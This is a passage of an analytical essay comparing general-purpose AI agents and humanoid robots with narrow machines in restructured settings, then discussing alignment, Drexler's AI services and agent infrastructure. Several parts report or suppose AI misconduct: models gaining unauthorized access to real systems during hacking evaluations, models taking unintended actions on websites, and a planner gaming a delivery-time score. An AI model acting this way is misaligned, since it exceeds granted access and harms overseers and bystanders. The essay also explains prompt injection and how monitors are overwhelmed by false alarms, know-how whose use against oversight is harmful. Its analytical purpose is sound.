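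Ownership changes the calculation too. Suppose the larger site does 10 million tasks a year for ten years, but the company's lease ends after five. The company would spread F over only 50 million tasks, and the agent would break even at 250 sites. When the lease ended, the company could take the agent with it but would have to leave any improvements to the landlord. A company with no rights over a place, such as a taxi company using city streets, may be unable to restructure it at any price.

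Some changes are worth making only if other companies make them too, as shipping lines found with container sizes. Suppose converting to a shared standard costs a company $10 million and saves it $0.5 million for every trading partner that also converts. A company with 30 partners gains $5 million if they all convert and loses $10 million if none do. Each company may therefore wait for the others. A general-purpose agent avoids this problem because it can work with whatever format a partner already uses.

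Frequent product changes also favor flexibility. A book from the National Academies Press noted that flexible manufacturing systems are worth more to a company that makes goods in batches and often alters them than to a mass producer of standard parts. If the larger hypothetical site had to rebuild once for a new product, at half the original cost, restructuring would come to $22 million. Adapting the agent a second time would add only $0.5 million, so the agent would break even at about 182 sites.

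The agent's greatest advantage may be that its developer can recover the $2 billion from customers who do different kinds of work, such as law firms, laboratories and software companies, while a restructured warehouse is useful only as a warehouse. If those other customers have already covered the $2 billion, the larger site's own costs for using the agent are $10.5 million, and the developer could charge up to $6.5 million more before restructuring became cheaper. Sharing the development cost is probably why a company with a small or changeable task would choose a general-purpose agent even when a narrow system could do the job.

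### General agents that help with rebuilding

A general-purpose agent that sets up the work for simpler machines also lowers the cost of restructuring. Suppose $6 million of the invented site's $10 million goes on design and programming and $4 million on equipment. If an agent could do the design and programming at negligible cost, F would fall to $4 million. If it then handled the 2% of exceptions at its usual 10 cents each, the average running cost would fall from 7 cents to 5.2 cents. These are the totals when other users have already paid for the agent's development:

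| | 1 million tasks | 100 million tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Restructured site, people handle exceptions | $10.07 million | $17 million |
| Agent does every task | $0.6 million | $10.5 million |
| Agent designs the site and handles exceptions | $4.55 million | $9.7 million |

The company should still give the agent every task at the small site, but the combination is cheapest at the large one. Exceptions are likely to be harder than ordinary tasks, but the combination remains cheapest as long as using the agent costs less than 50 cents per exception.

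How much an agent can reduce F, the cost of rebuilding, depends on what the money is spent on. For a software interface, it goes mostly to design, programming and testing, which general models can increasingly do. A warehouse also needs floors, shelves and robots, and a better plan does little to lower the price of steel. An agent that redesigns a port cannot make the shipping lines agree on a standard, although it could reduce the cost of converting once they had agreed.

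Lower design costs would make restructuring worthwhile at more sites and move much routine work from general-purpose agents to simple machines, but they would not remove the need for the agents. In the combined case, the agent handles only 2 million of the 100 million tasks, yet the site would cost $7.3 million more without it.

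## Robots for places designed for people

Most homes, hospital wards and small workshops will never have enough repeated work to pay for rebuilding them around machines. People designed these places for human bodies, with stairs sized for human legs and handles and switches within reach of human arms. The main argument against restructuring is that a robot with a humanlike body could work in all of them as they are.

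Figure, a Californian company that makes humanoid robots, says in its *Roadmap to a positive future powered by AI* that engineers can build either an environment for robots or robots for the human environment. It expects the first option to require millions of different machines and the second to require "one humanoid robot with a general interface, serving millions of tasks". Figure counts 2.3 billion households worldwide. If altering each home for simpler robots cost an illustrative $5,000, the total would be $11.5 trillion. A single robot design could spread its development cost across all those homes, and the break-even formula favors a general-purpose agent when costs can be shared this way.

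The companies making this argument have a lot to gain from it. In September 2025, Figure announced more than $1 billion in funding at a valuation of $39 billion (Figure, 2025). Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has predicted that its Optimus humanoid could become the biggest product ever made, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article. Agility Robotics, which makes the Digit humanoid, went public in November 2026.

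Giving a robot a human shape solves only part of the problem, because buildings are designed for human abilities as well as human bodies. A cluttered drawer is easy to use for someone who can pick out a spoon by sight or touch, and a staircase is safe for someone who can keep their balance while carrying a box.

A humanoid can also work with the simpler machines already in a building instead of replacing them. Floridi uses the dishwasher as an example of a robot with its own envelope, but people still have to load and unload it. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a robot that does both in a full-size kitchen in four minutes.

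### How one model controls many robots

A general robot policy is a single model that chooses a robot's actions in many tasks, and often for many kinds of robot. Most are vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and an instruction and produce movements:

next movements = π(images, instruction, joint positions),

where π is the policy. If the instruction is to put a cup in the sink, the output is a short series of commands for the robot's motors. The robot carries them out, takes new images and runs the model again, so it can correct a grasp that missed.

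Developers usually start with a model that has already learned from text and images, so it can recognize a teapot and associate it with water. They then train it on records of movement. A person steers a robot by remote control while a computer stores the camera images and motor commands, and the model learns to predict the commands from the images. Records from many robots and tasks help it learn how objects behave when pushed or lifted. Developers often fine-tune the model for a particular job by training it further on examples of that job. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the roboticist Benjie Holson says this involves a person guiding the robot through the task hundreds of times.

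Movement data is scarce for the reason Polanyi gave. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) points out that nobody posts instructions online for how to move an arm while cleaning a greasy pan, because people know how to do it without being able to explain it. The company, which develops general robot policies, therefore has to collect examples of the movements.

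### Tests in unfamiliar homes

*π0.5* (April 2025) reported a test of a Physical Intelligence model in three real homes that were not in its training data. Two types of robot put dishes in the sink, laundry in a basket and loose items in a drawer. They succeeded consistently in each home, which earlier models of this kind had not come close to doing. But three homes are too few to estimate how often the robots would fail in others.

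In a larger test in September 2026, Figure rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and sent in humanoids running a model called Helix 2.5 to tidy living rooms, make beds and fold towels. The robots succeeded in 237 of 420 trials, or 56%, according to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次「空手」进陌生人家* (2026), a Chinese news report. Figure left the homes' furniture in place and collected no data there beforehand.

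According to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务*, a robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys in a living room to pass, and a single safety intervention by a person made the trial a failure. Figure had already trained the robots on the same three chores in other places, so the test showed that they could repeat a known chore in a new home with new objects, but not that they could work out a new one.

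A robot that completes 56% of chores is much more reliable at each step. If it has to pick up 14 toys and every mistake is final, clearing the room 56% of the time requires handling each toy correctly about 96% of the time, because 0.96¹⁴ is about 0.56. To clear the room 95% of the time, it would have to get each toy right 99.6% of the time, which means cutting its error rate per toy to about a tenth. Recovering from mistakes would also help. In one of Figure's videos, the robot missed the last item, changed its angle and tried again.

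That living room took about a minute and a half, but folding four towels took more than five minutes, according to 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务* (2026). Most people could probably fold them in about a minute.

Figure attributes most of the improvement to videos of people. It pays members of the public to record themselves doing everyday tasks, and it trained Helix 2.5 on these recordings first. A version trained on the same examples of the three chores, but not on the videos, succeeded in only 9% of trials. The model's errors in predicting movements also fell steadily with each doubling of the amount of video, up to eight times the smallest amount. This suggests that more data will help, but we can't work out from prediction error how much video the model would need to complete 95% of chores. Salvador (2026) judged in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* that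 these demonstrations were still far from dependable housework.

### Language models as robot controllers

General-purpose AI models can now control a robot arm without training on the task. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) tested an OpenAI model on ten tasks, such as stacking blocks in order and turning a mug the right way. The model succeeded in 49 of 50 trials, while π0.5, also without training on those tasks, succeeded in 18. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) tried GPT-6 Astra on RoboDojo, a harder and more varied set of tasks, with much less consistent results:

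| Tasks | GPT-6 Astra | Robot policy |
|---|---|---|
| Ten tasks with one arm | 98% | 36% (π0.5) |
| RoboDojo, average | 22.5% | 19.3% (DM0.5) |
| RoboDojo, "push_T" | 60% | 0.7% (Xiaomi-Robotics-1) |
| RoboDojo, "make_kong" | 0% | 90% (G0.5) |

DM0.5 was the best public robot policy overall, and it still beat GPT-6 Astra on tasks that required precision, memory or many steps. The last two rows are extreme cases, but they show that a buyer could not assume a model good at one task would be able to do another.

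Speed is another obstacle. In *MESA* (2026), a related model, GPT-6.1-Sol, controlled a simulated two-armed robot and typically needed 13 seconds of computing for every second of robot movement. That delay doesn't matter when the robot is picking up a block from a table, but it is too long to catch a slipping cup. Robot policies are fast enough to react, so engineers may use a language model to interpret the request and a robot policy to handle the movement.

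Robot policies also remain sensitive to unfamiliar conditions. *X2Real* (2026) tested four policies in simulation, and all did worse when conditions differed from those in training, with one falling from 53.9% to 34.3%. In *MESA*'s simulated setting, π0.5 completed under 2% of the intermediate steps without being adapted to it. Its success in three real homes in 2025 therefore did not mean it would work in every setting.

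### Touch, dexterity and falling

In September 2025 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that the humanoid makers' approach would fail. Brooks has built humanoids, but he also has a commercial interest, because his company now sells wheeled warehouse robots.

Brooks's main objection was that video of people's hands doesn't record what they feel. A human hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. In one laboratory video, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With her fingertips numbed, she takes four times as long. Brooks argued that machine learning had succeeded with speech and images only after engineers had found good ways to record and process the signals, and that nobody had done this for touch.

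He also pointed out that no one had made jointed robot fingers strong and durable enough for industrial work. Factories mostly use two-fingered grippers and suction cups. Shippers have adopted soft packaging that suction cups can grab easily, which is another case of changing the object to suit the machine. Brooks predicted that profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away.

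Brooks cited 15 household challenges that his colleague Holson had just published as examples of what robots could not do. Within months, Physical Intelligence's robots had completed 11 of them, including using a key and spreading peanut butter. The robots had no force sensors, but the model could estimate how hard they were pressing because a camera near the gripper showed how the rubber fingertips and the object bent. Most of the tasks needed under nine hours of training data.

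The robots succeeded in 52% of attempts on average, while a comparison model without earlier training on robot data never succeeded. This is good evidence that Brooks underestimated what robots could learn from cameras, but weaker evidence that they will soon be dependable, since Holson warned that they might fail with a different table, different lighting or a different sock. The result doesn't support the case for humanlike hands, because the robots used simple grippers. One of the hardest challenges, turning a shirt the right way out, was impossible because the gripper would not fit inside the sleeve.

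Cameras are least useful when objects are hidden from view, as in Brooks's example of reaching into a bag and finding the right object by feel. Amazon gave its Vulcan picking robot a sense of touch so it could work in densely packed bins, and Figure has redesigned the hands and sensors of its latest humanoid.

Brooks's other objection was that large walking robots are dangerous. They put a lot of energy into their legs to stay upright, and one that loses its balance can hit someone with a fast-moving metal limb. If a robot doubles in every dimension, its mass rises eightfold, and Brooks estimated that the energy needed to move it rises at least as much. The energy of a simple fall rises sixteenfold, because the heavier body also falls from twice the height. He advised people to stay at least three meters from a full-size walking robot.

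A reader who appears to work for Agility commented on the essay that companies can keep humanoids in work cells, areas physically separated from people, as they do with other industrial robots. The reader called two years a conservative estimate for a robot safe enough to leave the cell in an industrial setting. But a robot in a cell loses much of the benefit of fitting into human spaces, and Brooks had already asked why anyone would then choose a humanoid over a special-purpose machine. In Figure's home test, a person came close enough to hand the robot a basket, but a test that small could easily miss a rare, serious fall.

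Wheels would remove much of this danger. Holson prefers a wheeled base with arms and a head, since a walking robot that loses power falls over. Brooks expects companies to keep the name "humanoid" while replacing legs with wheels and hands with grippers. A wheeled robot could not climb stairs, but many hospitals and offices already have ramps and elevators installed for people who use wheelchairs.

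### Humanoids at work in late 2026

Manufacturers shipped more than 38,000 humanoids in the first nine months of 2026, including more than 16,000 in the third quarter, according to Counterpoint Research figures in HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*. Theme parks, shops and other public venues accounted for most of the growth. Le Fil Robotique's *AgiBot livre son 20 000e robot* (2026) reports that more than 300 robots from AgiBot, the Chinese company that leads the market, began regular service at an indoor theme park in Zhuhai on September 24. Greeting or entertaining visitors probably takes less dexterity than making a bed, and an indoor park has one operator who can arrange the space to suit the robots.

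Humanoids are still rare in factories compared with robots in prepared settings. Euronews' *Five million robots now work in factories as humanoid hype is tested* (2026) puts the number of factory robots at five million. Even if every humanoid shipped in the first nine months of 2026 had gone to a factory, they would have added less than 1% to that total.

Figure's most mature deployment was at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, where its previous model worked ten-hour shifts every day for 11 months, according to Sacra's *figure ai*. A photograph with Salvador's article shows production equipment and safety fencing behind the robot. Figure had always planned to begin with "structured and repetitive" work, so its first robots went to the kind of place where restructuring is already most worthwhile.

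Other industrial projects are still at the trial stage. The CODEW's *Autonomous & Robotics Watch* (2026) reports that Agility has a pilot at AGCO, a maker of farm machinery. Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026) reports that GXO, which runs warehouses for other businesses, plans to use up to 1,000 of Apptronik's Apollo humanoids over four years if trials succeed. GXO will pay for them as a service, which leaves Apptronik with more of the risk if the robots perform badly.

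A general policy still needs preparation for each job. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announced a service that lets customers upload their own data and fine-tune the company's models for their robots. One customer, whose robots pack orders, also has a remote team that intervenes when the robots need help. Fine-tuning and remote help take less work than rebuilding a warehouse, but a simple comparison between a humanoid and a worker would leave out the cost of adapting the robot and handling exceptions.

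Price is another obstacle. Black (2026) wrote in *These Humanoid Robots Will Bring Clarity to All the Hype* that the relatively high cost of Agility's robots hindered widespread adoption, and that the company was losing money as it expanded production. Musk has suggested that Optimus could cost as little as $20,000 and could go on sale to the public by the end of 2027.

At that price, a robot that worked 2,000 hours a year for five years would cost $2 an hour, before electricity, repairs and supervision. A household that used it for one hour a day would pay about $11 an hour. Working slowly would matter less at home than on a production line, because the robot could fold towels while everyone was out, provided the household trusted it to work unsupervised.

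### Places that are hard to rebuild

The case for restructuring is weakest in homes, because homes differ widely and each task is done seldom. A family that did one load of laundry a day would do about 3,650 loads in ten years. Spending $5,000 on alterations to help a simple laundry robot would add $1.37 to each load, and the alterations might not help with cooking or cleaning. The robot would also be useless to a neighbor with a different floor plan.

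Building sites are difficult in a different way, because the workplace changes every day and disappears when the job is finished. Builders can avoid some of this by making wall panels or whole bathrooms in a factory and assembling them on site. Repairs to old buildings rarely allow that, since workers often don't know what is behind a wall until they open it. A robot's success at folding towels is weak evidence that it could do this work.

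A hospital can reserve corridors and elevators for delivery robots, but its patients will still differ from one another. Helping someone out of bed requires close contact, good balance and a quick response if the person slips. Brooks's safety objection applies most strongly to this kind of work, and tests with toys and towels do not show that a robot can do it safely.

The Economist's *Humanoid robots are coming* (2026) suggests that humanoid robots may go to homes first. General robots can now do a few chores in homes they have never entered, though not reliably enough for a family to depend on. Holson now thinks useful home robots are at least six years away, down from at least 15. He underestimated progress once and may be doing so again, but he also noted that Waymo was driving on roads in 2009 and didn't sell him a ride until 2024.

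The first chores worth giving these robots are probably those where failure does little harm, such as picking up toys. A robot that left a pan on a lit stove could burn the house down. Families could also make the work easier without rebuilding anything, for example by keeping the laundry basket in one place, replacing round doorknobs with levers and clearing the floor before the robot starts.

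## What happens to the alignment problem

Limiting what a machine can do, and where it works, makes it easier to get the machine to do what people intend. For example, a robot that can only fold towels on a table cannot leave a pan on a lit stove. But someone still has to state the task correctly and notice when conditions go beyond the limits, and someone or something has to decide what several such machines should do together.

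### Why bounded tasks are easier to align

Like the Roomba, the hospital's delivery robot can take few actions. It cannot change a prescription, so nobody has to train it not to. Its goal is also easy to state and measure. The right box should reach the right ward within, say, 20 minutes. If the hospital asked a general-purpose agent to help the nurses, defining a score that separated good help from bad would be much harder.

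Testing is easier too. The robot's route has six two-state conditions, and the hospital could try each of their 64 combinations 50 times, in 3,200 practice deliveries. If none fails, and the mix of conditions matches ordinary use, the hospital can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3 ÷ 3,200, or roughly 1 in 1,000. With 30 such conditions, there would be more than a billion combinations, and trying each one once, at one a minute, would take about 2,000 years.

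### What we need to know about a machine

The hospital can run these tests without understanding how the robot's software reaches its decisions. In *AI and the path to envelopment*, the philosopher Scott Robbins (2019) built an ethical argument on this point. He used enveloping, which Floridi had used to explain why machines succeed, to decide which machines are acceptable. Robbins argued that people can accept an opaque algorithm if they know its training data, inputs, function, outputs and boundaries (the situations it should encounter).

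The first two columns here draw on Robbins's examples, and the last applies the same questions to the agents now in use:

| | Mole classifier | Driverless car | General-purpose agent on a computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Labeled pictures of moles | Records of driving | Huge collections of text, images and practice tasks |
| Inputs | A picture of a mole | Anything that happens on or near a road | Any text or screen |
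| Function | Classify the mole | Drive from one place to another | Whatever the user asks |
| Outputs | Malignant or not | Steering, speeding up, braking | Anything the connected software can do |
| Boundaries | Patients like those in the training pictures | The roads it may use | The accounts and programs it can reach |

A strict limit on one property can make up for ignorance about another. Robbins pointed out that AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, would be harmless even if someone fed it live video from security cameras all over the world, because it can only output a legal move. A machine with swinging hammers and unknown inputs might also be acceptable if it fought other robots in a sealed arena.

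Robbins's favorable examples include software that analyzes emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It outputs only yes or no, so anyone can work through the four possible results. The worst is a "no" when the patient is having a cardiac arrest, and Robbins judged this no worse than a call without the software. That holds only if the operator listens as carefully as before. An operator who relies on the software may ask fewer questions after a "no", so the envelope has to include the people who use the output.

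Robbins considered it unethical to use a machine when its envelope is too difficult to build, and gave driverless cars as an example. Waymo's crash record is a good reason to doubt this. Nobody can list everything its cars may encounter, but they have had fewer injury crashes than the average driver on the same streets. Measured results can substitute for a complete list of inputs if failures are frequent enough to count and small enough for society to bear while the evidence accumulates. This approach doesn't work for a failure that might happen only once and do enormous damage.

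Robbins acknowledged that general AI would fail his test because it has many functions and unlimited inputs. In 2019 he dismissed this objection, saying that such a machine was not even on the horizon. Companies now use general models as agents every day, so his argument implies that they should either stop or limit the agents' outputs much more strictly.

### Checking a proof and checking its statement

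Machine-checked mathematics is one of the few fields where people can let general models work almost freely and still trust the result. Mathematicians write definitions, statements and proofs in a language such as Lean, and a program checks every step. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* explains that the hard part is rewriting the proof, because authors skip steps that seem obvious and Lean needs every step.

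The largest example is the classification of finite simple groups. A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Any two transformations in a group combine to give another in the group, and each can be undone. Simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. Under the classification, every finite simple group either belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which runs to about 15,000 pages.

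Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents that rewrote this proof in 24 days. The result is 43.1 million lines long. Reading it at one line a second without stopping would take more than 16 months, but nobody has to, because Lean has checked it. The work also exposed 34 noteworthy problems in the published record. The most substantial was in the argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, reports that their proof takes an alternative route around this problem.

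Whether the agents were well aligned hardly affects whether the proof can be trusted. Even an agent that had learned to produce convincing fake proofs could not get one past the checker unless the checker had a flaw. But Lean cannot check whether the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the classification. Suppose a programmer defined one family so loosely that it included every finite group. The statement that every finite simple group is on the list would then be trivially true, and Lean would accept a very short proof of it.

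Smaller slips are harder to notice. *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean* (Höhn, 2026) formally defines many of the groups, with their exact parameter ranges. One family, the small Ree groups, has a member for each whole number m ≥ 1, but m = 0 gives a group that is not simple. If someone typed m ≥ 0 instead, the list would contain a false entry, but Lean would still accept the classification, since a longer list only makes it easier for every simple group to be on it.

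Höhn's project can catch such mistakes because it also proves that the groups it defines are simple, and that proof would fail for the false entry. So far the project covers eight of the infinite families and 15 of the 26 exceptions. Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean* describes how the company translated a 7,500-page reference work on geometry into Lean and linked each formal statement to the matching passage, so a mathematician can compare the two.

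People therefore have much less to check than before, but they still have to check the rest, and how much that is varies by theorem. Under Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2, and a student could compare that statement with its formal version in a minute. The classification, however, depends on definitions that only specialists can judge.

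Mathematicians had agreed on those definitions long before any AI used them, an advantage few other tasks have. If the hospital scores its robot on travel time from the pharmacy to the ward, a robot that drops the box outside the ward door gets an excellent score. Robbins gave a similar example with AlphaGo. If its function were to stop the opponent from winning, and it could do more than make legal moves, knocking over the board would count as success.

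### Outside the tested conditions

The hospital's estimate of 1 failure in 1,000 applies only to the conditions it tested. Suppose 1% of real deliveries happen in other conditions, such as a flooded corridor, and the robot might fail in all of them. The hospital can promise only that the overall failure rate is at most about 1.1%, eleven times the tested figure. More tests in the tested conditions could not bring that limit below 1%, so the hospital would have to test the other conditions or make the robot stop when it encounters them.

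Stopping requires someone or something to detect that conditions have changed. Robbins compared a Roomba with an imagined robot that guides blind people outdoors. The Roomba's owner can check one floor and remove anything that might cause trouble, but nobody can check everywhere a guide robot might go.

Some boundaries are invisible even in a fixed setting. Robbins noted that developers had trained skin cancer software mostly on pictures of fair-skinned patients, and that it did worse on darker skin. The software still accepts a picture of a mole on dark skin and gives an answer in the usual form, so a clinic that doesn't know about the training data has no reason to doubt the answer.

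A boundary can also fail because somebody set it up wrongly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that a misconfigured test environment gave some of its models internet access during evaluations of their hacking ability, and that these models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. The company had deliberately turned off the models' usual safeguards for these tests. It blamed both its own security practices and the models' willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. The delivery robot would be harmless on the wrong floor of the hospital because it can do so little. A general-purpose agent given a narrow task still has all its other abilities, so it can do much more harm when a boundary fails.

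### A general agent made of narrow services

If narrow systems are easier to align, people might try to get everything they want from a large number of them. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, made the most detailed case for this in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He called the idea comprehensive AI services.

Drexler argued that people want AI to do jobs such as driving a car, designing a spacecraft or caring for a patient, and that any system that does the job well will satisfy them. Such jobs break down into tasks, and a separate service can do each one. No fixed set of services could cover every task, because new tasks keep appearing. But developing a service is also a series of tasks, such as interpreting the customer's request, building a system and testing it, and AI can do more and more of them. A collection of services that can develop any service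 it lacks has general ability, even if none of those services is a general-purpose agent. Drexler concluded that general-purpose agents "offer no compelling value".

He used translation as an example of a service that could be extremely capable and still safe, arguing that broad knowledge does not bring broad goals with it. A better translator might need deep knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology, but it would still take in one text, put out another and stop. If developers optimize it for quality and efficiency, they also remove any computation that does not contribute to translating.

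Drexler's proposal amounts to enveloping each service within an AI system, with the interfaces between services forming the envelope. Developers can test a service separately, restrict the information it receives and reset its memory between jobs. They can also have one service propose a design and several others, built independently, check it for faults. Developers can do all of this without understanding how each service works internally.

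He wrote that there was "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and that people would probably build general agents unless someone actively prevented it. Good development services would make such agents easier to build and would also help people with harmful aims. Services might also interact in ways that resembled a dangerous agent.

### Replies from Ngo and Gwern

Richard Ngo's *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) argues that the proposed services become harder to make safe as they become more powerful, but that weak services are hard to combine into something that can compete with a single agent. Ngo, an AI safety researcher, accepted that services might replace people in most intellectually demanding jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman system. He thought that superintelligence made of services was much less likely to cause a catastrophe, but did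 not expect it to remain competitive.

Ngo argued that many tasks do not divide neatly. While writing his reply to Drexler, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went. It is hard to see how a service that understands ideas could pass that impression to another that writes essays. Developers could let the services learn their own ways of communicating, but people might then be unable to understand what each service does, and the safety benefits Drexler describes depend on that understanding. Ngo also argued that people use the same mental faculties for most tasks. If many services need the same abilities, it is more efficient to put them in one system, especially one that can pick up new tasks without retraining.

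*Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* recounts a related proposal from 2012, when Holden Karnofsky suggested that advanced AI could be a tool like Google Maps, which suggests a route and leaves the driving to the user. The writer Gwern Branwen replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that having a person approve each step slows everything down. If the person accounts for a share h of the time a process takes, no improvement in the AI can make the whole process more than 1/h times faster. If h is one half, the process can at most double in speed. Once the AI's half of the work is ten times faster, the person accounts for 91% of the remaining time, and removing the person becomes very tempting.

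Gwern also argued that acting makes a system more intelligent. An agent can choose which examples to learn from, run experiments and decide how long to work on a problem. AlphaGo first learned to predict human players' moves and reached superhuman strength only by playing against itself. An agent can also behave like a tool by only answering questions, so in principle it should never perform worse than a tool. This last point concerns ability and does not account for the work needed to make sure that the agent refrains from acting when it should.

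Gwern's arguments apply less directly to Drexler than to Karnofsky, because Drexler's services can act on the world, as a driving service does, and can learn by trial and error during development. But Gwern also quotes a point from the philosopher Nick Bostrom that applies to both proposals. Building special-purpose software for every task in the economy would take so long that some tasks would change before anyone finished. Drexler's development services are meant to solve this problem, and whether they can depends on how general the system running them must be.

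### Who plans for the narrow machines

Kiva's job manager planned for hundreds of robots without being a general-purpose agent, because every job was to bring a pod to a station. Combining services for unfamiliar jobs is harder. Ngo thought it would take an overseer that understood the world broadly and could carry out plans over long periods. Such an overseer might be dangerous even if every service under it were safe, because it could use the services to pursue its own goals.

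Suppose the hospital puts a planner in charge of its delivery robots and elevators, and scores it on delivery times. The planner reserves every elevator for the robots, and patients on their way to surgery have to wait. Each robot does what its designers specified, so tests of the robots would find nothing wrong. The alignment problem is now in the planner's goal and in the range of equipment it controls.

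Ngo guessed that Drexler would build the overseer from bounded services too. If so, they disagreed mainly about how well such an overseer could compete. Drexler also expected companies and armies to hand over fast tactical decisions but keep strategic ones, where speed matters less and people have time to evaluate an AI's advice. Ngo doubted this would last, because a company has little reason to keep a chief executive who can no longer improve on the AI's advice. The company may then give the combined system an open-ended goal such as maximizing shareholder value, a danger Drexler also recognized. Some researchers call the slow loss of human influence through many such decisions gradual disempowerment.

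### The argument and today's models

Drexler expected general ability to come from increasingly automated development of services. He thought that putting it in a single agent would be harder and would require conceptual breakthroughs. Ngo was closer to right on this point. Companies now use the same general model to write software, translate, operate websites and, in experiments, control a robot arm without training on the task. The shared abilities were so useful that developers put them in one system first and adapted it to particular jobs afterward.

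Gwern was largely right that developers would turn tools into agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, which warns about the dangers of advanced AI, attributes this to commercial demand from users. The evidence for his claim about intelligence is more mixed. Language models acquired much of their broad knowledge by predicting text, which involves no action in the world. Developers then trained them further by trial and error on tasks such as programming, as his argument would suggest.

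Drexler's account describes how companies use these models better than it describes the models themselves. A company typically gives a general model a job description, a list of functions it can call and a conversation that ends. Developers usually train and test a version before they release it, which preserves his separation between development and use. Axiom's staff divided a huge proof among dozens of agents and used a separate program to check the work, much as he recommended. Narrow machines also remain cheaper for frequent, uniform tasks, so general models have not made specialized services obsolete.

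The open question is whether a general model stays within the role a company gives it. Drexler's translator had to, since it could only output text, but an agent with a web browser can take many other actions. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, with minimal impact in the cases found so far, and the company suspended live internet access in its internal evaluations. Suspending access restricts the models' environment immediately, while changing their behavior takes further training and testing.

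### Traffic rules for agents

Agents cannot do useful work online while disconnected, so their surroundings need rules. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposed shared systems outside the agents that would shape how they affect the world. It compared training an agent to behave well to training a driver, and agent infrastructure to traffic lights, roundabouts and speed cameras. Roads need both, because some drivers are careless and even good drivers make mistakes.

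These are some of the systems they described:

| System | What it does | A limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Identity binding | Links an agent's actions to a person or company, as a license plate links a car to its owner | Reduces anonymity, and a security failure could expose users' data |
| Certification | Vouches for facts about an agent, such as which tools it can use | Nobody knows how to verify some important properties |
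| Agent ID | Identifies one running copy of an agent and any helpers it creates | Attackers can use it to choose targets |
| Agent channel | Separates agents' traffic from people's | Does little if few agents use it |

An agent channel would let a website shut out agents during an emergency while staying open to people. For instance, if a malicious message were spreading from agent to agent, the site could close the channel until engineers had dealt with the message.

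Certification has failed before in a similar setting. A company then called TRUSTe certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. Chan and colleagues cite Edelman's 2009 finding that certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones. A dishonest site has more to gain from a certificate than an honest one, and the same would be true of the operator of a dishonest agent.

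Chan and colleagues thought there might be little time to introduce agent channels. Agents then had trouble with screens made for people, so an easier interface would be a reason to use the channels, but that advantage would disappear as agents improved. The advantage has since shrunk a good deal, and the strongest models do about as well through screens as through functions. Lower cost and higher speed still give operators a reason to use the channels.

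Companies have made more progress on connecting agents than on holding anyone responsible for them. Bandara and colleagues list several protocols besides MCP, including one from Google and one from IBM that let agents talk to each other. A shared message format helps two agents arrange a purchase, but it doesn't determine who must pay if one of them had no authority to buy.

### Permissions, speed and reach

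A structured interface can enforce limits that a screen usually cannot. An agent that logs in with an employee's password can typically do anything the employee can. If the agent has to call functions instead, an online shop could limit it to refunds of $50 each and 20 an hour, so the shop would lose at most $1,000 an hour in refunds whatever went wrong with the agent. The server can also record every call, so investigators don't have to reconstruct what the agent did from its clicks.

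Permissions that are safe separately may be unsafe in combination. An agent that can only read a company's files cannot leak them, and one that can only send messages has little to leak, but an agent that can do both can send confidential files to a stranger. Robbins reached a similar conclusion about driverless cars, which contain many well-defined programs. He wanted people to evaluate the whole car as well as each part, because passengers and pedestrians are exposed to what the whole car does.

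The agent might send those files because an attacker has hijacked it. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read, such as a product review, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. Chan and colleagues noted that interfaces made for agents would give attackers fewer places to hide instructions than ordinary web pages do. These interfaces would not stop the attacks, because the agent would still have to read text that other people wrote.

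A better interface also increases the damage that a hijacked or misaligned agent can do before anyone stops it. The number of harmful actions is roughly the agent's speed multiplied by the time it takes to detect the problem. Suppose an agent clicking through a website completes one action every ten seconds, and its operator needs ten minutes to notice something wrong. The agent will have taken 60 actions by then. Through an interface that accepts 50 calls a second, it could take 30,000. To keep the number at 60, the operator would have to stop the agent within 1.2 seconds.

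Chan and colleagues suggested looser speed limits to attract agents to agent channels, which creates a tension in the plan because looser limits also extend an agent's reach. Shared protocols such as MCP extend it too, by giving a hijacked agent easy access to every service its user has authorized.

No person can react in 1.2 seconds, so part of the supervision has to be automatic. Chan and colleagues described an oversight layer, which combines a monitor that flags suspicious actions with a way for a person or a trusted program to block them. Such monitoring is difficult because harmful actions are rare. If 10 of an agent's 100,000 actions are harmful, a monitor that catches 95% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones will flag about 1,000 harmless actions and 9 or 10 harmful ones. Because more than 99% of the warnings are false, a reviewer may soon approve everything.

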